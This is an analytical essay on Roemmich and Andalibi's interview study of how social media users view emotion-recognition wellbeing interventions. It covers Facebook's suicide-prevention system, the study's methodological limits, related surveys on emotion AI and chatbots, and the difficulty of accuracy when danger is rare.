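# Roemmich and Andalibi's study of emotion recognition and wellbeing interventions on social media

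## What the study asked and how the interviews were done

In their 2021 paper *Data Subjects’ Conceptualizations of and Attitudes Toward Automatic Emotion Recognition-Enabled Wellbeing Interventions*, Roemmich and Andalibi studied how social media users in the United States imagine and feel about a platform that infers their emotions from their posts and intervenes to support their wellbeing. They interviewed thirteen adults, most of whom disliked the idea. Those who saw benefits saw them mainly for other people.

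Kat Roemmich and Nazanin Andalibi wrote the paper at the University of Michigan. Andalibi, of the School of Information, had earlier studied how people disclose pregnancy loss, sexual abuse and depression on social media. The paper received an honorable mention for best paper at CSCW 2021, a conference on computer-supported cooperative work. Scholars of law, psychiatry and computing had already criticised emotion recognition systems at length, mostly without asking the people whose posts supply the data. Roemmich and Andalibi set out to record those people's views rather than decide whether the systems should exist.

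Emotion recognition is software that infers a person's emotional state from data such as posts, voice or facial expression. Roemmich and Andalibi's later papers call it emotion AI. Much of the computing research starts from the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory of six basic emotions: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Some researchers find that scheme too rigid. The software may be designed to detect what someone felt when posting or to predict what they will feel later, and the interviews covered both.

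Roemmich and Andalibi use "wellbeing intervention" to mean anything a platform does automatically, after inferring a user's emotions, that it intends or presents as support for that user. This includes measures presented as support whose real purpose is commercial. They use "automatically" loosely, since in their main real example a person makes the most serious decision.

Roemmich and Andalibi use "data subject" to mean a person whose data makes emotion recognition possible and who may be affected by its use. This includes someone whose old posts helped train a model, even if the platform never flags that person. The term has a different meaning in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which emphasizes whether data can identify a person.

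### Facebook's suicide-prevention system

The main real example is Facebook's system for finding posts by people at risk of suicide. As Roemmich and Andalibi describe it, text models score posts and flag users who may be in imminent danger. The platform gives the user the number of the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline and offers a chat with a crisis worker. A human reviewer also decides whether the company will ask the police for a welfare check, a visit to see whether the person is in danger.

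Facebook's *Under the hood suicide prevention tools powered by AI* (2018) explains how posts were scored. The first model split text into n-grams, which are chunks of varying length, and compared how often each appeared in posts that expressed suicidal thoughts and in posts that did not. Chunks much more common in the suicidal posts got a higher weight, chunks much more common in the others got a negative one, and the weights together gave a new post its score. One such model scored the post and a second scored the comments under it. A random forest, which pools the output of many decision trees, then combined the two scores with facts such as the hour and the day of the week. If the result was high enough, the post went to a reviewer. The engineers later added neural networks that place words of similar meaning close together. They trained one on comments from cases serious enough for a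 possible visit in person, where friends tended to write things like "Tell me where you are."

The hard part was recognizing exaggeration, such as when people write that they have so much homework they want to kill themselves. According to *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018), early versions of the model sent reviewers too many such posts from people who were in no danger. Results improved once the team trained the model on posts that other users had reported as worrying but reviewers had judged harmless. Neither of Facebook's two descriptions of this work gives an error rate.

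Card's description also differs from the 2021 paper on the order of events. In Card's description, a trained employee looks at the post first, and the poster sees helpline numbers and prompts to contact a friend only if that employee judges them to be at risk. In the paper's version, help is offered before a reviewer looks at the post. This matters because the study's participants compared help from software with help from people, and by Facebook's account an employee decides whether to send even the mildest response.

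Whether the system recognises emotions at all is also debatable. It measures how closely a post resembles earlier posts that reviewers had confirmed as suicidal, and it never labels anyone sad or afraid. Roemmich and Andalibi's definition is broad enough to include it, but anyone who objects to software that detects feelings would still have to argue that the objection applies to this system.

Both of Facebook's articles have carried a notice since September 2021 that their details may be out of date, but the practice continues. *Suicide prevention*, an undated page from Facebook's parent company, Meta, describes machine learning that looks for signs of distress in posts and live video on Facebook and Instagram, with staff review and, in serious cases, a request to the emergency services. Meta (2026) reported in July that it had made more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services worldwide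 during the previous year. Card had counted just over 1,000 wellness checks in the system's first year or so, but that figure covers only cases that software had found, while Meta's covers any post that came to the company's attention, including those that users reported.

Meta is now extending the approach beyond posts. It is building a way to contact emergency services about conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, and it already alerts parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account if the teenager's chats suggest a risk of self-harm. Bell (2026) reported in *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* that the company brought its parental alerts about repeated self-harm searches to Facebook in October 2026. The scenario in the 2021 study concerned something a person had chosen to post for others to read, so the interviews bear only indirectly on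 searches and chatbot conversations.

### What earlier research had left out

When Roemmich and Andalibi wrote, a few studies had already asked users about related practices. Elizabeth Ford and colleagues had surveyed people about Facebook using posts to target mental health advertising. Respondents disliked the idea of algorithms analysing their posts, and disliked human reviewers doing it even more. Andalibi and Buss, in *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media* (2020), had asked about emotion recognition in general: what people think emotions are, how they would react to a platform detecting theirs, and what risks they foresee.

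Neither study asked what people think when the stated purpose of emotion recognition is to help them. There was good reason to expect that purpose would matter, because one of Andalibi and Buss's participants said their feelings about a prediction depended more on how the information was used than on the fact that a platform had made it.

### The interviews

The researchers advertised the study through their own social media accounts and contacts, and on the Craigslist pages for Detroit and Houston, chosen for their large racial and ethnic minority populations. A screening survey drew 100 responses. The researchers invited 20 respondents who had had both good and bad emotional experiences in the past year and had posted about them. They sent the invitations in stages so they could look for identities and experiences still missing from the sample. Thirteen people took part by phone or video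 and received $30 each. The interviews lasted 77 to 120 minutes and averaged 106. Three participants knew one of the interviewers, so the other interviewer spoke with them.

Nine of the thirteen participants were women and one was a man; the others described themselves as gender-fluid, agender and genderqueer. Eight were white, two Black, two Asian and one Indian. Their average age was 32.4. Eleven used Facebook regularly, and eleven had at least a college degree. Roemmich and Andalibi say they did not seek a representative sample, and only a much larger survey could show how common these views are. They also say that education may have affected the answers, because graduates tend to have stronger support networks and so may see less need for help from a platform. None of the participants were teenagers, the group that Meta's newest alerts concern.

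The interviewer began each interview by asking what the participant had posted about experiences such as a new job or a break-up, what they thought happened to such data, and how much privacy they expected. Participants could look at the posts as they talked. The interviewer then shared a document with two versions of a scenario, one for a positive experience and one for a negative, in random order. In each version, participants were to imagine that they had posted about the experience on the site they used most, that they had made their feelings unmistakable to any reader, and that the site had then "used computational methods to detect what emotions" they felt at the time.

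The scenario made the emotion obvious, which removed much of the difficulty of detecting it. This helps separate discomfort with the inference itself from worry about mistakes. The scenario also presents emotion recognition at its least intrusive, because the software picks up only what the user has already told everyone. Participants might well have responded more harshly to facial analysis, or to software that guessed at depression from the colours in someone's photographs.

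The interviewer then asked about prediction, including why companies might want to predict people's moods. After that came the 2021 paper's central question, which was how the participant would feel about the platform using the detection or prediction "to support your wellbeing or help you feel better". This wording favours the platform, which makes the negative answers more telling. The order of the questions favours negative answers, though, because participants who had just discussed a company's reasons for predicting their mood were likely to have its motives in mind when asked about the offer of help. Distrust of those motives was one of the study's main themes.

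The interviewers deliberately did not say what form the support would take. This let participants bring up possibilities that a researcher's list might have missed, and it showed what people expect of platforms when nobody has described a product to them. But it also meant that participants were judging different things. One had in mind the suicide hotline number that Google displays above certain searches, another pictured an advertisement for a clinical trial, and a third thought of someone monitoring posts for hints of a school shooting. A finding that most participants were negative therefore applies to the general idea, not to Facebook's system or any other. The researchers also did not try to link answers to particular details of the scenario, so the study cannot show whether people mind more when the post is sad.

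Another weakness of imagined situations is that people may not act as they say they would. Roemmich and Andalibi reply that people in emotional settings respond to scenarios much as they do in life. They cite a 1998 article by Rhidian Hughes on the use of such vignettes in a study of drug injecting and HIV risk, a subject quite different from social media. Their better defence is that they wanted to learn what people value and fear, and scenarios are enough for that. The study did not require participants to have received an intervention from a platform, so it gives no systematic evidence of what receiving one is like.

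Participants had to have posted about their emotions on social media, so they could reason from real events. This requirement also excluded people who keep their feelings off social media, though Facebook scans their posts too. Some of them may stay silent because they fear this kind of analysis, and leaving them out would make the sample seem more accepting than users at large. But several participants already guarded their privacy carefully, and Roemmich and Andalibi acknowledge that such people may have been more willing to volunteer. It is unclear which effect is larger.

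The researchers analysed the transcripts using open coding, then axial coding. In open coding, a researcher gives each passage a short label for what it is about. Axial coding relates the labels and groups them under broader themes. For example, a remark that a therapist "went to grad school for it" might first be labelled "training"; in the finished paper it appears under the theme of personal and professional expertise. One researcher coded five interviews and went over every code with Andalibi, then coded five more, then the last three. Those three produced no new themes, and the team stopped recruiting because the accounts had begun to sound alike. With participants this similar in education, that is fair evidence that the researchers had heard the main concerns of this sort of user, but little evidence about the concerns of others. The paper also tends to report "some" or "several" participants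 without a count, so a reader often cannot tell whether a theme came from three people or nine.

### The same thirteen people as in 2020

Roemmich and Andalibi cite the 2020 paper as earlier work with similar results. The published details leave little doubt that both studies had the same participants, but Roemmich and Andalibi do not mention this.

| | Andalibi and Buss (2020) | Roemmich and Andalibi (2021) |
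|---|---|---|
| Screening responses, invitations, interviews | 100, 20, 13 | 100, 20, 13 |
| Length of interviews | 77–120 minutes, average 106 | 77–120 minutes, average 106 |
| Payment | $30 | $30 |
| Gender | 9 women, 1 man, 3 others | 9 women, 1 man, 3 others |
| Race | 8 white, 2 Black, 2 Asian, 1 Indian | 8 white, 2 Black, 2 Asian, 1 Indian |
| Average age | 32.4 (from the listed ages) | 32.4 |
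| Youngest participant | 20 | 22 |
| Least schooling | High school | Some high school |

Both teams also recruited through Craigslist in Detroit and Houston, and both had three participants who knew an interviewer. In the 2021 acknowledgments, Roemmich and Andalibi thank Justin Buss, Andalibi's co-author in 2020, for helping collect the data. The mismatch in the youngest age looks like an error in the later paper, because changing the 20-year-old in the 2020 list to 22 would raise the average to 32.5.

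Both papers draw on the same long set of interviews. This is not improper, and the 2021 paper says that it reports only part of the data. However, because the data are shared, the papers' agreement is not independent confirmation, and anyone counting studies in which users object to emotion recognition should count them as one.

The overlap also lets a reader follow individuals from one paper to the other. The participant numbers seem to match, since the 2020 table lists P5 as a Tumblr user and P5 talks about private Tumblr posts in the 2021 paper. P12, a 52-year-old woman, told Andalibi and Buss that emotion detection without her knowledge would be like having cameras in her house. In the 2021 paper, P12 is among the most favorable toward health information matched to her own condition: "I think it's great, it's free help, you know?"

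## Why participants objected, and what benefits and harms they saw

Most participants compared the imagined platform with the people who would normally comfort them, such as therapists and friends. Roemmich and Andalibi grouped these comparisons under four qualities that participants thought human helpers have and AI lacks: helpfulness and authentic care, personal and professional expertise, morality, and benevolence through shared humanity. The supporting quotations come from seven of the thirteen participants, and about half come from two of them, P3 and P5.

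### What participants thought AI lacked

P1, who had been suicidal, said that the hotline number Google shows above the results of searches about suicide "did not strike me as very effective". P1 also doubted that a computer could choose the right information for someone in distress. This is the closest the paper comes to a report from someone who has received automatic help, but Google's system was much simpler than emotion recognition, since it responded to the words of a search and inferred nothing about P1's emotions. P1 wanted "real empathy from a real person", but was also unenthusiastic about the people who answer hotlines, and thought that talking to a stranger was not the best help in the long term.

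When P5 wrote a private post on Tumblr, most friends either clicked the heart button or ignored it because it made them uncomfortable. An algorithm would at least not ignore the post out of discomfort. But P5 said the algorithm "is not there out of any form of interpersonal care", even if a person had put it there. On this view, care depends on why someone responds, so a more attentive program would not provide it.

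Participants' objections about expertise concerned both training and personal ties. P10 thought that telling someone they had a clinical problem, or were likely to develop one, took "a lot of information and often a medical professional". P3 said that therapists had studied the subject and also had "a certain amount of community attached", and that people who tweet about being sad would still rather call a friend. P3's point is more about trust than skill. Most participants already had people to turn to and struggled to see what need a platform would fill. Technical progress could weaken P10's objection the most, because researchers can test whether software assesses people as well as a clinician does.

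Participants' moral concerns were mainly about companies' financial motives. Therapists have to follow professional codes, but P2 was not convinced that a company's financial interests would let it put "ethical incentives" first. P9 said some support might feel nice when you're lonely, but a sales motive would change how people saw it: "It's just trying to sell you something."

Under the fourth attribute, benevolence through shared humanity, P3 was uneasy that an algorithm has no wants and is unlike the person it deals with, because "that thing in the wrong hands can do a lot of damage". Roemmich and Andalibi take P3 to mean that a person's moral sense offers some protection against being used by bad actors, which an algorithm lacks. As P3 said, better accuracy would not resolve this concern. The other remarks under this heading are objections to being watched, and would apply to a human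 watcher as well. P13 thought a nudge to get an illness checked might be useful but perhaps "a little too intrusive", and P5 called the idea creepy.

### The software and the company behind it

Much of this is distrust of companies, although Roemmich and Andalibi present it all as a contrast between humans and AI. If a public hospital ran the same software, P9's worry about selling would mostly go away, but P3's worry about a thing with no humanity would remain. If Facebook instead paid sympathetic nurses to read posts and write to people, P3 might be reassured, but P9 would have no reason to be. P5's remark about care, "why would they care?", is also partly about the operator, because P5 could not imagine anyone installing such an algorithm to help people.

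Some participants brought up the idea of a different operator themselves. P3 said they could trust a newcomer whose app was based on neuroscience and psychiatric research, and P5 could accept medical or academic use. Both had been among the sharpest critics, so distrust of platforms probably explains much of the hostility. Roemmich and Andalibi also cite a study by Costello and Floegel, in which people with mental illness were wary of automated assessments and mood-tracking apps and suspicious of the profit motive behind them.

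### Benefits and harms for other people

The interviewers did not ask directly about benefits or harms, so participants raised these themselves. A minority became more favourable when they thought about other people. The clearest example was P8, who disliked the idea at an individual level but, when thinking of queer youth and others who post on Facebook in a crisis, said "maybe I'm okay with it", as long as there were limits.

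Participants saw three kinds of benefit. Several would accept emotion recognition in support of academic research on mental health, though P5 and P7 insisted that people should know about it. P5 saw no good reason for secrecy, because telling people would be unlikely to distort the results of such a large study. Several also thought emotion recognition could bring support to isolated people. P6 mentioned users who have no family to intervene and post on social media as a cry for help, and P8 contrasted offering resources at an acute moment with advertising a weight-loss pill. More participants mentioned preventing serious harm than any other benefit. P11 thought intervention could be very good for people who were an immediate threat to themselves, and P6 thought closer monitoring of posts might mean fewer school shootings.

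Participants may have viewed interventions more favorably for others than for themselves because they did not feel they needed help. But they also pictured generic advice or a disguised advertisement when thinking about themselves, and suicide and violence when thinking about others. The difference in their answers may therefore be partly due to how serious the imagined situations were. We cannot tell from the interviews, because the scenarios did not ask participants to imagine being in acute danger themselves. Roemmich and Andalibi suspect that company publicity also shaped the positive answers.

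The gap between participants' views of interventions for others and for themselves also has exceptions. Roemmich and Andalibi write that the participants who saw better access to support as a benefit remained uncomfortable about interventions for themselves. But P12, one of the three people they quote on that benefit, said "I would like that" about information on new treatments for her own condition. The participants who spoke for isolated people or children in trouble were not describing themselves, so their approval is weak evidence that those groups would approve.

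Most participants expected harm to others as well. The paper names four harms and illustrates each with one person:

| Harm | Participant | What the participant said |
|---|---|---|
| Re-traumatization | P10 | A machine that tells people they sound angry could make them angrier |
| Inaccurate health information | P7 | Uneducated people would assume Facebook was accurate and overreact |
| Surveillance | P3 | Parents might want to use the technology to monitor their children |
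| Action on wrong predictions | P6 | Someone could face an investigation over a post that meant something else |

The evidence is weakest for re-traumatization. P10 imagined a user snapping back, "All right, machine. Calm down. Leave me alone." In this quotation, P10 describes irritation and doesn't mention an earlier trauma or its return. A clumsy message could plausibly hurt someone who has experienced trauma, but showing this would require evidence from people to whom it has happened. P7's worry is also secondhand, since it concerns how people with less schooling would behave, and the study interviewed very few of them. P3's fear has more support, because Meta has since introduced alerts to parents about teenagers' searches and chatbot conversations. These are close to what P3 had in mind, although P3 said they understood why parents would want such alerts.

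The four people in the table also saw benefits. P3, P6 and P7 also appear on the favourable side in the paper, and P10 began by saying that the technology could help people. P6 argued both for and against monitoring in a single answer. Roemmich and Andalibi describe a favourable minority and an unfavourable majority, but their quotations suggest that many participants saw both benefits and harms and differed in which they gave more weight.

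### What larger surveys found

The survey on mental health advertising that preceded the interviews is a check on several of these patterns. In *Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression*, Ford, Curlewis and colleagues (2019) asked 183 UK social media users about software that would analyse Facebook posts for signs of depression, so that charities could advertise their services to the right people. They recruited partly through mental health charities, and 62 percent of respondents had had depressive symptoms serious enough to make them think about seeking help. The survey ran from February to October 2018, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook data broke that March, so distrust of Facebook was probably unusually high.

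When told to suppose that the technique worked well, 60 percent of respondents supported it in general, 44 percent would consent to the analysis of their own posts, and 15 percent would be comfortable with it without their explicit consent. The drop from 60 to 44 percent resembles the difference between self and others in the interviews, and here both questions were about the same imagined service. The drop from 44 to 15 percent, which concerns permission, is larger.

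Ford and colleagues also varied who would benefit from the targeting. On a five-point scale where 3 was neutral, average comfort was 2.44 when the analysis served brands and businesses, 2.76 when it was used for health advice from a body such as the National Health Service, and 2.79 when it served mental health charities. Comfort was slightly higher for health advice and charities than for businesses, but still below neutral. Facebook would presumably hold the data in every case, so these results do not show how people would feel about a system that involved no company.

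Participants in Ford and colleagues' study were less comfortable with a person analysing their posts (an average of 2.25) than with an algorithm doing so (2.68). This is compatible with the 2021 interviews, in which participants wanted humans, because they were mostly talking about who should help, while Ford and colleagues asked who should read the posts. Someone can want to be comforted by a friend and still dislike the idea of a stranger going through their posts. A platform that adds human reviewers to make its system safer may therefore make it feel more intrusive.

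The benefits and fears in the British survey were much the same as in the interviews. Respondents tended to agree that the software could find people who struggle to seek help in real life (3.58), and agreed more strongly that they would worry about their privacy (3.91). Some feared that insurers or lenders would get the results. One expected a dark sense of humour to set off false alarms. Of 44 people who answered a question about posting when their mood was very low, 33 said they posted less than usual, so the software would have fewer posts to analyse when these people most needed help.

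People were also divided about emotion AI in healthcare, where a platform's profits should matter less. For *Emotion AI Use in U.S. Mental Healthcare* (2024), Roemmich, Corvite and colleagues analysed written answers from 395 US adults. Respondents hoped that emotion AI would improve diagnosis and treatment, and feared that it would make both less accurate and more biased. Some thought it could help patients disclose things they found hard to say, while others expected it to speak for patients and reduce their contact with clinicians. Respondents thought it might detect people at risk of self-harm, but might also wrongly flag people who were not. They also thought that inferences about a patient could help others understand mental health, or that others could misuse them. The study describes the range of views but does not measure how common each was. Since the fears about accuracy and lost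 contact arose in a medical setting, they cannot come only from dislike of social media companies.

In *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, Roemmich and Andalibi gave people short descriptions of emotion AI in those two settings. They varied the kind of data it used and which of fourteen purposes it served, all meant to benefit workers or patients. Participants generally judged it unfavourably, even though the descriptions assumed consent and confidentiality.

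*Public Perceptions About Emotion AI Use Across Contexts in the United States*, a 2025 survey of nearly 600 people by Andalibi and Alexis Shore Ingber, is the broadest comparison of settings. It covered eleven contexts, including social media, healthcare, work, education, border control, cars and children's toys. Comfort was low in all of them, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Feeling unheard* (2025). It was highest in healthcare, while social media was among the uses that caused particular unease, along with job interviews and consumer research. People were somewhat more comfortable with software that detects happiness or surprise, but wellbeing interventions on social media mostly look for negative feelings.

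People with disabilities were significantly less comfortable, but people of colour were generally more comfortable than white people, except in a few contexts such as public spaces and job interviews. (The university also reported in its summary that "minorities" were less comfortable, without saying which ones.) The University of Michigan School of Information reported a similar split in a separate study of attitudes to AI in general. Disabled participants held negative views, particularly those who were neurodivergent or had mental health conditions, while Black participants were more positive than white ones. The study's researchers suggest that the positive views may reflect a hopeful or pragmatic openness to technology, and caution that they do not mean AI is working well for Black communities.

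The finding on mental health conditions matters most here because wellbeing interventions are aimed at many of the same people. In the British survey, 41 percent of respondents with a history of depression would consent to the analysis of their posts, compared with 53 percent of the others. This difference is in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

Andalibi worked on all of these American studies of emotion AI, so a result from another group is useful. Bakir, Laffer and McStay (2024) held focus groups in the UK, then surveyed 2,068 people nationally. The two main worries were emotion profiling on social media and toys that respond to a child's emotions. But they were studying manipulation, and people who fear manipulation in general might still accept a message offering help.

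### Chatbots, and help that people ask for

In 2021 participants mostly pictured automatic support as a phone number, an advertisement or generic advice, and P1 doubted that a computer could serve the right information. Millions of people have since talked to chatbots about their feelings, and some of the contrast between human and AI care is now out of date. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) describes a May 2026 poll of Americans who use chatbots for social or emotional purposes, an estimated 27 percent of adult internet users. Of these users, 59 percent agreed that AI gives them the support they need, and half found it at least moderately helpful for talking about their mental health.

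The doubts about whether AI cares have held up better. Only 36 percent agreed that AI cares about their wellbeing. Asked whom they would rather talk to, 59 percent chose friends and family, 11 percent chose AI, and most of the rest valued both about equally. One user wrote that AI "doesn't care about me" but was good at making it feel as though it did, which is consistent with P5's view.

These people had already chosen to use chatbots, and the definition is loose enough to include someone who only wanted to be entertained. Self-reports on this subject can also mislead. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026), a survey in seven Western countries, warns that people may overstate their use of AI for emotional support because it seems normal, or understate it because of stigma.

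The wider public is more doubtful. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, report a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026:

| Effect on people who use chatbots for support | Stress | Depression | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly helpful | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| Mostly harmful | 29% | 36% | 39% |
| Neither | 18% | 14% | 14% |
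| Unsure | 31% | 33% | 27% |

Even among adults under 30, who are more likely than older adults to use chatbots for emotional support, 49 percent said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, while 23 percent said they do more to help. Opinion again varied by race. Asian adults were more likely to say that chatbots help with loneliness (37 percent) than that they hurt (25 percent), while white adults were much more likely to say that they hurt. The survey included only Asian adults who speak English.

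Kikuchi and colleagues asked about the effect on people who use chatbots, so most respondents were judging for others. Taken together with users' own answers, their responses reverse the pattern of 2021, when some participants thought automatic support might be acceptable for others but did not want it themselves. The comparison is rough because the two polls asked different people different questions. One plausible explanation for the reversal is that people who use a chatbot for support have chosen it, whereas the 2021 participants were imagining something a platform would do to them.

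Growing use of chatbots is poor evidence that people would now welcome offers of help prompted by their social media posts. Neither 2026 poll asked about such offers. People who open a chatbot choose when to do so, know that software will read their message, and can close the window. But a person who posts about a break-up is writing to friends, and may first learn that software is also reading when the platform offers help.

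Some users may value chatbots because no one acts on what they say. One person in the Imagining the Digital Future Center poll described AI as a place to "vent my suicidal feelings without fear of judgment or action". Meta's plan to contact emergency services about some conversations with its chatbot might save lives, but it would also give people who feel this way a reason to stop confiding in it.

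## Testing a system for accuracy, fit to context and good outcomes

Some participants in the 2021 study rejected automatic support regardless of its quality, but others could imagine accepting it under certain conditions. Roemmich and Andalibi group these conditions into accuracy, contextual sensitivity and positive outcome. They urge platforms to meet them but do not specify how a platform would show that it had done so. Each condition has a convenient measurement that can make a bad system look good.

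### Accuracy when danger is rare

P3 said that if someone retweets grim things or writes that they want to die, it may seem clear that somebody should call them, but "That's not always accurate", and acting on it might do more harm than good. P12 cared more about getting relevant information from a credible source. A platform could achieve much of that by asking users what they want to hear about. The accuracy P3 wanted is harder to achieve, because people in imminent danger write only a tiny share of all posts.

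An example with made-up numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose a platform scans a million posts, each by a different person, and 100 of those people are in imminent danger. The software flags 90 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else. A human reviewer then forwards 90 percent of the true alarms and 5 percent of the false ones. The last two rows of the table show a stricter threshold, at which the software flags 70 percent of the people in danger and 0.1 percent of everyone else.

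| Stage | People in danger | People not in danger | Share in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Software flags | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Reviewer passes on | 81 | 500 | 14% |
| Software flags (stricter) | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| Reviewer passes on (stricter) | 63 | 50 | 56% |

At the first threshold, the system correctly flags 90 percent of the hundred people in danger, but it also flags 1 percent of the nearly one million who are not, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. The reviewer throws out 95 percent of the false alarms, but six of every seven people still flagged are in no danger.

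Accuracy in the usual technical sense does not reflect any of this. Grill and Andalibi (2022), in *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy*, define it as the number of correct classifications out of all data points. By that measure, the software at the first threshold is 99 percent accurate, but software that never flagged anybody would score 99.99 percent. A company could therefore truthfully advertise 99 percent accuracy for a system even though more than 99 in 100 of its alarms are false.

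A platform that wanted to meet P3's condition would have to report two other figures: the share of people in danger that it finds, and the share of its flags that are right. The first is hard to measure because nobody reviews the posts the software doesn't flag. In the example, there are about 990,000 of these posts, and ten are from people in danger. If the platform checked 10,000 of the unflagged posts at random, it would have about a 90% chance of finding none of the ten, and might conclude that it was missing no one.

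Calculating the second figure requires finding out whether each flagged person was in danger. Reviewers' verdicts are the easiest standard to use, but Facebook trained its software on such verdicts, so agreement with reviewers mostly shows that the software has learned to imitate them. Meta's count of referrals to emergency services doesn't make up for the missing error rates, because a company could make that many referrals whether 14 percent or 56 percent of them were right.

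A system can be accurate overall and still perform poorly for some groups. Grill and Andalibi cite research showing that commercial facial recognition was much less accurate for Black women than for white men, and that software for detecting emotion in text showed racial and gender bias. A platform would need to report its errors separately for different groups of users.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In the example, the stricter setting spares about 450 people a needless referral, but the platform fails to refer 18 more people who are in danger, or one for every 25 people spared. The 56 percent is probably optimistic. The false alarms that remain under a stricter threshold look most like real danger, so a reviewer would also find them harder to reject.

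The right threshold for flagging someone depends on what happens next. A platform could reasonably use a loose threshold for showing a helpline number, since an unneeded one does most people little harm, and a much stricter threshold for sending the police, since an unneeded visit can do great harm. The conflict remains at any threshold because the people harmed by false alarms are not the people helped by true ones.

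### Why better accuracy can make people less comfortable

Grill and Andalibi mainly studied what people think of the accuracy and transparency of emotion recognition. Some of their participants disliked it more when it was more accurate. P7 said, "If it's not accurate, I'm probably more okay with it", and found accurate inference bizarre. P3 said that more accurate detection "would probably freak me out more". P1 was not very worried yet because they thought computers probably had a hard time reading emotions.

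The 2022 paper's interviews are almost certainly the same ones as in the 2021 paper. The screening numbers, interview lengths, payment and participants' average age match, and both papers include a remark by P5 about a study to "better understand and assist people mentally". Grill and Andalibi say only that their paper is part of a larger project, and they date the interviews to the summer of 2019. The 2022 paper therefore adds no new participants, but it does report what they said about accuracy.

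P3 worried in one paper that the software would be wrong and in the other that it would be right. Both worries can hold, because a platform that acts on a wrong inference may act on the wrong person, while a correct inference gives the company information the user may not have meant to share, even if the platform does nothing with it. More accurate software would reduce the first problem but worsen the second, so accuracy alone is unlikely to win over someone like P3. Alexis Shore Ingber, Andalibi's co-author on the later survey of eleven settings, told the University of Michigan School of Information that emotion AI raises serious privacy concerns even if its inferences are inaccurate.

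The interviews also covered cases in which a user had only hinted at a feeling or had not mentioned it at all. P1 found such predictions creepy, and accurate ones "even creepier", because it would be unclear where the information had come from. This supports the suspicion that participants would have reacted more harshly to a more intrusive system than to the scenario in the 2021 paper.

Not every participant saw accuracy as a threat. P8 would prefer the software to be accurate, and would be upset if it took a snarky post about her child as a sign of real intent. P7 disliked accurate inference but was happier with accurate advertising. After a break-up, P7 would accept a discount at a yoga studio but would be hurt by advertisements for engagement photographers. P7 wanted a fitting response in that case, which software can fail to give even when it correctly identifies sadness.

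P10 said that if people trust a system that predicts their feelings, the prediction may become a "self-fulfilling prophecy", especially for young people who are still learning to understand their emotions. Grill and Andalibi add that this could create a loop in which people's feelings come to match the software's categories and its measured accuracy rises. A platform that checked its predictions against users' later moods would count these self-fulfilled predictions as successes. The interviews cannot show whether this happens, but a platform could test for it by hiding some predictions from users and checking whether those came true less often.

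Grill and Andalibi conclude that designers should treat ambiguity and inaccuracy as desirable because they leave people room to be known on their own terms. This aim is reasonable for a system that recommends posts or advertisements, but hard to reconcile with a system that may call the police, because deliberate vagueness would send help to the wrong people. For a wellbeing intervention, collecting less data and making fewer inferences would serve the same aim with less risk.

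### Which uses people accept, and from whom

Roemmich and Andalibi use "contextual sensitivity" to mean that participants' acceptance depended on the kind of problem and the kind of help. P7 thought an advertisement for a nearby clinical trial could save the life of someone with a rare disease, but the same targeting for mental illness seemed "more slimy", perhaps because of stigma. P8 would allow intervention when someone was searching for ways to kill themselves or hurt another person, and said that "would probably be the line for me".

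A suicide-prevention system is acceptable under P8's distinction but may not be under P7's. However, P7 was talking about advertising and may not have objected to a helpline number. Each distinction comes from only one participant, so we cannot tell from the interviews which matters to most people.

Roemmich and Andalibi's later study of work and healthcare used the theory of contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. They asked 300 US adults, chosen to match the population by age, sex and race, to rate 56 situations in which an employer or healthcare provider inferred emotions from either speech and text or facial expressions. Ratings ran from 0 (very uncomfortable) to 100 (very comfortable). A second sample consisted of 385 people who were people of colour, belonged to a gender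 minority or had experienced mental illness.

The table shows how much some purposes raised or lowered comfort in the first sample, compared with the general purpose of gaining insight into people's wellbeing. Differences smaller than about 1.9 points could easily be due to chance.

| Purpose | At work | In healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Finding people at risk of harming others | +6.4 | −0.3 |
| Sharing the information with academic researchers | +4.2 | −2.6 |
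| Finding people at risk of harming themselves | +3.2 | −0.3 |
| Diagnosing neurological disorders early | +0.6 | +2.2 |
| Diagnosing mental illness early | −1.3 | −2.0 |
| Offering automatic support, such as wellbeing tips | +1.7 | −3.5 |
| Developing a program to conduct therapy | +1.7 | −7.9 |

In healthcare, people were about four points more comfortable with early diagnosis of disorders such as dementia or ADHD than of mental illness, which gives some support to P7's distinction. The line P8 drew has support at work, where preventing harm was among the most acceptable purposes, but that purpose made no clear difference in healthcare. Sharing with researchers, which several of the 2021 participants favoured, raised comfort at work and lowered it in healthcare. Automatic support at a difficult moment, the purpose most like a wellbeing intervention, made people no more comfortable than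 the general purpose did at work, and less comfortable in healthcare.

The setting mattered more than any of these purposes. Average comfort with emotion AI in the first sample was 32.5 at work and 49.7 in healthcare, a gap of 17 points. Roemmich and Andalibi also give "predicted" scores that put healthcare below work, but those are for a person with no trust in the employer or provider, so the plain averages are a better guide. Trust also strongly predicted comfort. Someone who scored 50 points higher on trust in their employer's handling of sensitive information was about 27 points more comfortable with emotion AI at work, other things being equal. The equivalent difference in healthcare was 22 points.

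This fits the interviews, in which much of the hostility was towards the company. It also suggests that a distrusted platform would gain little by choosing a more appealing purpose. But the study did not ask about social media, and trust may partly reflect a general ease with technology that would make people more comfortable anyway.

The type of data had a smaller effect. People were three to five points more comfortable with the analysis of speech and text than of faces, in both settings and both samples. The manuscript's introduction reverses this finding, but the results are clear. Software that analyses written posts therefore starts with a slight advantage over software that analyses photographs or video.

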